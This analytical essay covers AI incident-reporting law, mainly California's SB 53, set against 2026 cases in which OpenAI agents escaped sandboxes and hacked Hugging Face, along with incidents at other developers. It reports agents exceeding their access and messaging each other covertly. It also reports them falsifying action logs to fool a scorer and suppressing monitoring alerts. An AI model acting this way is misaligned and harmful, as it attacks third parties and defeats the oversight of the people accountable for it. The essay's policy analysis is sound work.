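According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for state lawmakers, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for not doing so. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger,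 and the committee noted that developers may be able to build a dangerous model with less of it as training becomes more efficient.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 obliges a developer to report any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
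2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Lost share value does not count as damage.

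The first three kinds require actual harm. Such a test would have allowed most of the Japanese concealment. The Monju leak, the 1997 waste plant fire and the Shika-1 chain reaction injured nobody, so PNC and Hokuriku Electric would not have had to report them to the government. JCO would have had to report its accident, and in fact did.

Only the fourth kind can cover a near miss, and a developer must establish several contested things before it applies. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that this is backwards, because a government collects reports to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous. Fukui Prefecture's agreement on Monju avoided this problem by listing plain events, such as any leak from equipment that holds sodium. The problem has already arisen with AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into the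 systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, California said the event fell below the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

SB 53's supporters wanted it mainly to produce evidence, not to raise alarms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes its purpose as generating more evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Yet the law does not require developers to report most near misses.

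### What a report contains and who reads it

The law's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The committee understood that the developer would still have to report to the emergency office within the 15 days. The clock starts when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company that has not yet decided whether an event qualifies could argue that the clock has not started.

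The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model. It need not include the cause or the developer's response. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, but this section does not require it. A duty to correct the first report would target what happened at PNC in 1997 and at Cruise in 2023, where managers learned the truth but left an incomplete or false account in place.

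SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption seems fair for a first report written in confusion. It would have protected the PNC section chief who misread a whiteboard, but not the managers who then looked for a witness.

The emergency office must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. The office may choose whether to review those reports. California's public records law does not apply to any of the reports, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal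 government or state agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security.

From 1 January 2027 the office must also publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, anonymised and combined, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If developers report only a handful of incidents a year, anonymising them may remove most of what other companies could learn from them. Japanese operators published minor faults plant by plant in a common database, which made it easier for other companies to learn from them.

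SB 53 also requires large developers to send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This duty is the closest in the law to the rule JCO broke, because it concerns how a company works before anything has gone wrong. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this type can reward a company for assessing less if nobody sets a minimum standard for the assessment. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess internal risks, but the developers write the framework themselves.

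### The million-dollar fine

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest report would cost a developer $100 million by delaying a new model. By the calculation used earlier for PNC, and counting only the fine, hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above 99%. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, which would have lowered that threshold only to 91%. Neither fine alone would deter a company this size, so the deterrent would have to be the loss of customers, investors and political goodwill after exposure.

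The fine at least punishes developers for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have fined developers for causing harm, by up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model and up to 30% for repeat offences. That would have given a developer that had caused harm more reason to hide it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

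New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version that kept the deadline but cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed with SB 315. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically and require reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

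A shared definition means developers don't have to classify the same event three ways, but it also means all three states miss the same events. The deadlines matter less than they seem to, because a developer covered by both New York and California will have to meet the shorter one, and neither deadline applies to an event outside the definition.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its definition of a serious incident is also based on harm, but is broader than California's and includes serious damage to property or the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

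A code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. A first report is due within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days of a death. Theft of a model's weights counts as such a breach even if nobody is hurt, which is a clear improvement on the American laws. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with sales of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. If an honest report cost that company €100 million, and being exposed after staying silent cost the same plus the maximum fine, silence would cost more on average once the chance of exposure passed 25%.

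The European duty applies to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer is still testing internally. This is a weakness because a company's most capable models are usually the ones it has not yet released. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* accepts that the duty has "key limitations" and urges regulators to interpret it by its purpose, so that serious incidents do not go unreported. SB 53 is stronger on this point because its duty also covers internal use.

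### Federal action and the threat to state laws

Congress has imposed no comparable duty. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, describes it as a scaled-back version of an order planned for two weeks earlier. The signed order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Early access may reveal dangers, but it does not oblige anyone to report what a model later does.

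A federal reporting duty might not work quickly either. In 2022 Congress ordered companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later the government had still not settled which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which warns that the phrase "critical safety incident" could cause the same problem.

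Congress may override the states. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and suspend for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. A duty to report incidents may or may not count as regulating development, and developers would have a reason to argue that it does.

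Under SB 53, California's emergency office can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of a report to the state, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law.

### How the California law became narrower

SB 53 exists because a stronger bill failed. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers prepare safety protocols before training a model, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have required them to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill, an unusual step in state legislation, as Pho reports, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

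In the veto message, Newsom said that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and worried about curtailing innovation. He then asked a group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended mandatory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to include such duties (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

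Lawmakers then cut the bill back. The committee listed the changes in its analysis, written six days after the last major amendments, and wrote that they were meant "to address opposition concerns".

| | Earlier draft of SB 53 | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable incidents | Some kinds counted without actual harm | Those kinds require actual harm |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
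| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Disclosed to the public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Prohibited unless reasonable and in good faith |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Technology department may only recommend |
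| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

This defeats a reporting duty without drawing much attention, and California has left an unusually clear record of it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. According to Pho, Wiener now thinks giving up the original draft was a mistake.

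Industry did not get everything it asked for. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that a $1 million fine was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and that 15 days was too little time to establish the facts. The objection to the deadline is weak, because the first report needs only a few sentences and the developer can amend it. The groups also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. For incident reports this would have been a serious mistake, because a developer could have stayed silent, waited to see whether the state found out, and then filed the report without penalty.

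Their other objections have more force. The associations pointed out that a small company can build a dangerous model, and the expert group had also warned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. They feared that summaries of internal risks could reach criminals or foreign governments if the state failed to protect them. A summary of how a model might help someone attack a power grid would be worth stealing, so there is a good case for keeping some of these documents out of public files. But the need for secrecy does not justify a narrow duty to report incidents, since the state could receive more reports and keep them just as secret.

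The best argument for the narrower law is that legislators did not know which rules would work. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. Rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They prefer to let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence and give the government means to check it. They are sympathetic to SB 53, and one of them, Cuéllar, co-led the group whose advice shaped the law and has since joined Anthropic. But the argument is reasonable, and Ziosi and colleagues also say that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

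Anthropic, one of the largest frontier developers, supported SB 53. It told the committee that the bill would write into law practices that it and other companies already followed, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. Both claims are plausible, and they imply that the law required rather little of the companies it covered.

### Who can safely speak up

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for giving the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager evidence of a breach of the law, or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the complaint.

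The late amendments removed contractors from the Act's protection. According to the committee, this leaves outside auditors and "red-teamers", the people companies hire to attack their models and find weaknesses, unprotected. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) says that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

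Staff have more protection than the word "illusion" suggests. California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, so it would probably cover an engineer outside the safety team who reported that the company had hidden a reportable incident. The industry letter used this to argue that SB 53 needed no special rules. But the general law does little for an employee who sees a danger that breaks no rule, and because so few incidents are reportable, most dangers will be of this kind. The expert group had suggested protecting good-faith reports on a broader range of activities for this reason.

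The criticism is justified as it applies to contractors. Contractors exposed two of TEPCO's deceptions. Japan's 1999 law at least left officials room to accept a complaint from a contractor's worker, whereas California's lawmakers deliberately excluded contractors.

### Newsom's order of September 2026

After a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, Newsom reopened the subject. On 18 September 2026 the governor signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on amending the law. It asked for advice on four changes:

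- requiring large developers to have independent verifiers on site
- having outside experts check the safety documents that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents

The last item refers to "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers", which amounts to an admission that the existing definition had missed them. The order also revived parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

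Neither the order nor the recommendations that followed on 18 November changed what developers have to report. The recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), propose that the state should set safety standards, expand incident reporting, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

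Two laws that Newsom signed in September may eventually help with detection. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors. But the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying those organisations, and neither law requires developers to give them or the auditors access.

Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised that he would act on the recommendations in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 7 December, the first day of the new session, lawmakers introduced bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Until the legislature amends the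 2025 definition, developers in California must report a model that escapes their control only if it injures someone, causes a catastrophe or deceives its developer.

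## How did AI developers disclose the incidents of 2026?

The first serious test of the state reporting laws came in July 2026, but the laws played almost no part in it. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report the incident. It made the announcement one day after it realised that its models were responsible, but about eight weeks after one of its teams had seen the first signs of trouble.

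### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models could hack. It sells one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers, and the other was a research model that it never meant to release. Both ran as agents, with each copy working through a task on its own, on computers that should have had no open connection to the internet. The agents found flaws in the software around them and used them to get online. OpenAI gave the dates of these events in a technical report on 26 August.

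| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use the internet without permission | An OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the agents, but the test continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI repairs a system the agents had taken over, then resumes testing | OpenAI's security leaders, who did not grasp how the agents were communicating |
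| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has hacked it | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | Neither company knows the source |
| 19 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings and make the connection | Both companies |
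| 21 July | OpenAI publishes | The public |

OpenAI's staff had most of the important facts before the break-in, but in different parts of the company. On 27 June responders worked out that agents from separate runs were leaving messages for each other and using a shared system to move around the network. Eight days later, when the agents' activity crashed that system, the people leading the response did not know what the messages meant. They followed an established security routine and told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw within a day. OpenAI had no comparable protocol for misbehaving models until it added one to its incident plan afterwards.

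The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, uses "should" instead of "could", and the evidence supports this franker wording. OpenAI also said that its newer monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June the test continued by default.

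Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised who was responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. When the companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had just found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

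OpenAI therefore had little chance of keeping the matter quiet, since Hugging Face would probably have traced the server within days. This puts the chance of exposure in the earlier calculation close to one, at which point even an operator with no scruples would report. OpenAI announced the incident quickly, on 21 July, but that is weak evidence of how it behaves when outsiders are unlikely to find out.

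OpenAI released the details more slowly. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it. At a security conference on 5 August it described the agents' messages, and three weeks later it published the full timeline, including the May sighting and the June alert.

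### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

OpenAI also invited three outside researchers to study the incident. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at the company and published a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's own. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

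OpenAI decided what the researchers could examine. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which matches what they mostly studied. OpenAI's period excluded the May sighting and the events of 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The researchers also agreed to leave out OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies.

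According to Mission Local, the San Francisco news site for which Pho writes, they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. The 27 June alert fell within the period they examined, but the decision to let the test continue was excluded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told the site that this leaves open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

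OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' text, apart from a general description of the terms the two parties had agreed. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings, though they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redaction.

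Despite these terms, OpenAI itself published the awkward facts of the May sighting and the June alert, but nobody independent has checked its account of them. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming it was not part of their task. OpenAI was more open about the agents' behaviour, giving the researchers more than a thousand unredacted records and inviting them back twice, the second time with fuller data after they had complained of gaps. There is therefore good outside evidence about what the agents did, but OpenAI's own account is the only source on what its staff did.

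### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In the remarks the site quotes, neither of them explained which test the hack failed, but it can be checked against the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

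Three of the four categories require actual harm, so they don't apply. The hack injured nobody, and the damage fell far short of what the law defines as a catastrophe. The conduct otherwise fits two of those three quite well, since it was both a loss of control and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

That leaves deception, which has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena went through them in July, when little was public, and found each one uncertain.

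The incident counts only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions and had done so, on a small scale, in about 7% of the records examined. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, but it would also use those records to find out what had happened.

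The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED interpreted the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the law's wording, which excludes only tests meant to elicit "this behavior".

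Finally, the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet because the hack caused limited financial harm and fell far short of mass injury. OpenAI's own statements give some support to the view that the incident met it. In August, the company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

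Snow's conclusion was defensible given what the public knew on 10 August. The finding about falsified records came out sixteen days later and makes the conclusion more open to challenge. OpenAI may have known more at the time. The researchers had sent it a first private report before 5 August, though they have not said whether that version covered the falsified records. The state was deciding whether the law applied to an event it knew about mainly from OpenAI's own announcements.

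If California had used a simpler rule, requiring a report whenever a model reached the internet without permission, the 15-day deadline would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the break-in. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, even counting from the alert of 27 June. Meeting either deadline would have depended on staff passing on the problem they saw, and at OpenAI the warning did not reach the leaders who needed it.

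The European duty to report is no clearer, because it may not cover unreleased models, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was on sale, and its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. The AI Office could argue that the Act therefore covers the incident. OpenAI could answer that the version in the test ran without the usual safeguards and so was not the product it sells, and that the harm was not serious enough for the duty to apply.

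KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies. But at the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any developer was complying with SB 53.

### The German website and OpenAI's disclosure page

In September Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local describes the incident as previously undisclosed and outside the scope of SB 53. It is the only OpenAI incident in these accounts that the press exposed before the company did. Mission Local does not say whether OpenAI knew about the hijacking when it published its August report. If it did, it hid the incident by leaving it out; otherwise, it had failed to detect a break-in by its own agents months after it happened.

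On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary set of rules for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The framework came with six reports from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

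By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later. The four newest entries dated from June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September.

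The delays probably come from searching old records with better tools. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all such training and testing after July, and a wider search turns up older incidents. There is a little evidence that detection has since improved. The latest incident on the page, in which a model acting as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, happened on 6 October and was public within ten days.

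The page is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour because, so far as these accounts show, no victim or journalist had found the wallet payment or the hospital download, and no law required OpenAI to publish them. But the page did not name the government website, and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Forlini asked which one it was. Officials in other countries could not tell whether the website was theirs, unless OpenAI had told them privately.

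### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted that their models had escaped their restrictions, and that the other developers' silence did not show whether their models had too. By the end of September, Meta and Google had made similar admissions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems before release.

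Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic blamed both the models, which had discounted signs that the systems were real, and its own error. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did. British government testers reported a fifth incident, so here too an outside body revealed something missing from the developer's own list.

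Less is known about Meta and Google. CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Hugging Face's announcement probably prompted these admissions, because it gave every developer a reason to search its own records and made admitting an incident less embarrassing. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's or Meta's incidents either.

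Disclosure can also fall short when there is no single incident to report. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

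The reason is plausible, and it also suits a company that would prefer to keep such evidence private. METR's finding shows that a risk report can mislead even when there is no accident to hide, and that outsiders needed internal data to notice the error. It does not show that Anthropic knew the August figure was too low. The incident-reporting laws do not cover this kind of error, though SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk might.

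### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack and subpoenaed OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August, and other states had told it to preserve its documents. Members of Congress also asked for records, with little success.

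California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Both are far older than SB 53 and neither lists reportable events, so the state does not have to prove that the hack was a critical safety incident.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public before the hack by promising strict control over its tests while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the state afterwards. OpenAI allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

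A month earlier, OpenAI's public page had listed 19 incidents, less than a quarter of the number given to the state. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since an agent can get around its restrictions without doing anything that meets the company's standard for publication. OpenAI may also have been investigating many of the cases, or may have found more in the meantime. The public has no way to judge what the company left out.

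Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. The total would be far larger if the court counted every misled customer instead. Bonta's other demands are a bigger threat to OpenAI than the penalties. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he also wants the company to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them.

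OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes Bonta calling the company's statements about the attack "self-serving". No court has yet ruled on these claims.

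### Late recognition and concealment

The events of 2026 support a fairly generous view of OpenAI. It published incidents that no outsider had found, and it gave the dates of its own missed warnings, which its investigators could not have done. It also paused some training, delayed its next model, Astra, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost. But much of that cost came from fixing the problem, and OpenAI would have had to pay it even if it had kept quiet. Disclosure itself led to the subpoenas, the lawsuit and the damage to its reputation.

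OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, have also called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack. A company that already publishes its incidents would lose little under a wider reporting duty, which would also bind competitors that publish less. Anthropic gave a similar reason for supporting SB 53. The proposal can be good even if it serves OpenAI's interests, and having called for a stronger law, OpenAI will find it harder to oppose a wider definition of a reportable incident.

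A less generous view is that OpenAI disclosed selectively. It let outsiders study its agents closely but not its own decisions. It published 19 incidents when the total was probably much higher, and the press revealed the German website incident. These are good reasons for someone other than the developer to set the terms of an investigation.

The accounts of the Hugging Face incident point to late recognition rather than deliberate concealment, which would require someone who understood what the agents had done and then chose to withhold or misstate it. The staff who saw the agents online in May and June seem to have treated them as a nuisance in a test. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a customer worried about its own data, which would be odd for a company that knew it was the source. A refusal to answer the state's subpoenas fully would come closer to concealment,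 but so far this is only an allegation by the party that is suing.

One drawback of the lawsuit is that it uses OpenAI's own disclosures against the company, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting stays voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out therefore has some force, although OpenAI's agents also caused the most serious known incident. If the state obtains the internal messages from late May and 27 June, they should show who understood what the agents were doing and whom they told.

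## What carries over from nuclear operators to AI developers?

An AI developer that discovers an embarrassing incident has the same choice that PNC and Hokuriku Electric had, which is to tell the authorities or hope that nobody finds out. But the chance of exposure and the harm from admitting the incident are different for a software company, and some of these differences discourage reporting.

### Where the two industries differ

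When Monju leaked, Fukui's officials knew whose accident it was and which building to enter, because a nuclear plant has a fixed address. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim is also a witness, and often a skilled one, as Hugging Face was. But the victim may be unable to tell whose model broke in. Reuters did not link the May hijacking of a German website to OpenAI until September. If an agent misbehaves only on its developer's own machines, outsiders see nothing, just as nobody outside Shika-1 could see the control rods slip.

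*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control from public sources, recommends that governments check whether existing data-retention rules cover the relevant internet traffic. It also suggests that companies share warning signs with each other in a structured way. These are still only proposals. For now, when a model attacks a third party, independent detection works better than it did in Japan, but it works no better for the internal near misses that would give the earliest warning.

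AI incidents also leave different evidence. Burning sodium left a mound of residue at Monju, and the corroded lid at Davis-Besse was there for years before anyone looked at it. A software incident leaves only records, which the developer holds and can delete. Those records can be much more detailed than anything a reactor leaves behind. Wijk and colleagues, for example, could read the agents' reasoning step by step. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that agents' memory systems may not keep enough for an investigator to trace what happened, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns. Some of OpenAI's agents had also falsified their own records. Software evidence favours honesty only if developers must preserve their logs, ideally with copies held elsewhere. TEPCO destroyed its inspection papers after a year, and the truth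 emerged because General Electric had kept its own.

Monju's operators had a clearer reporting duty than AI developers do, because Fukui's list of events left staff much less to interpret than California's definition of a critical safety incident does. The number of AI incidents is also open to dispute. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which may partly explain why OpenAI published 19 incidents but gave the state a figure above 80.

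Companies exploit this kind of vagueness. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research on American state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from the duty to notify. Companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key, and states that closed the loophole then received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Vagueness makes concealment easier for AI developers, but it is also the easiest of these differences to remove, because staff can recognise a model that has reached the internet without permission about as easily as a sodium leak.

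An AI developer that reports an incident honestly faces different risks from a nuclear operator. PNC needed the governor's consent to restart Monju and was defending a national programme that one leak could discredit. No governor has to approve a training run, and OpenAI's pause in some of its training lasted two weeks. But an AI developer's customers can leave faster. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half its revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. A customer who loses confidence in one model can probably buy another in the same place.

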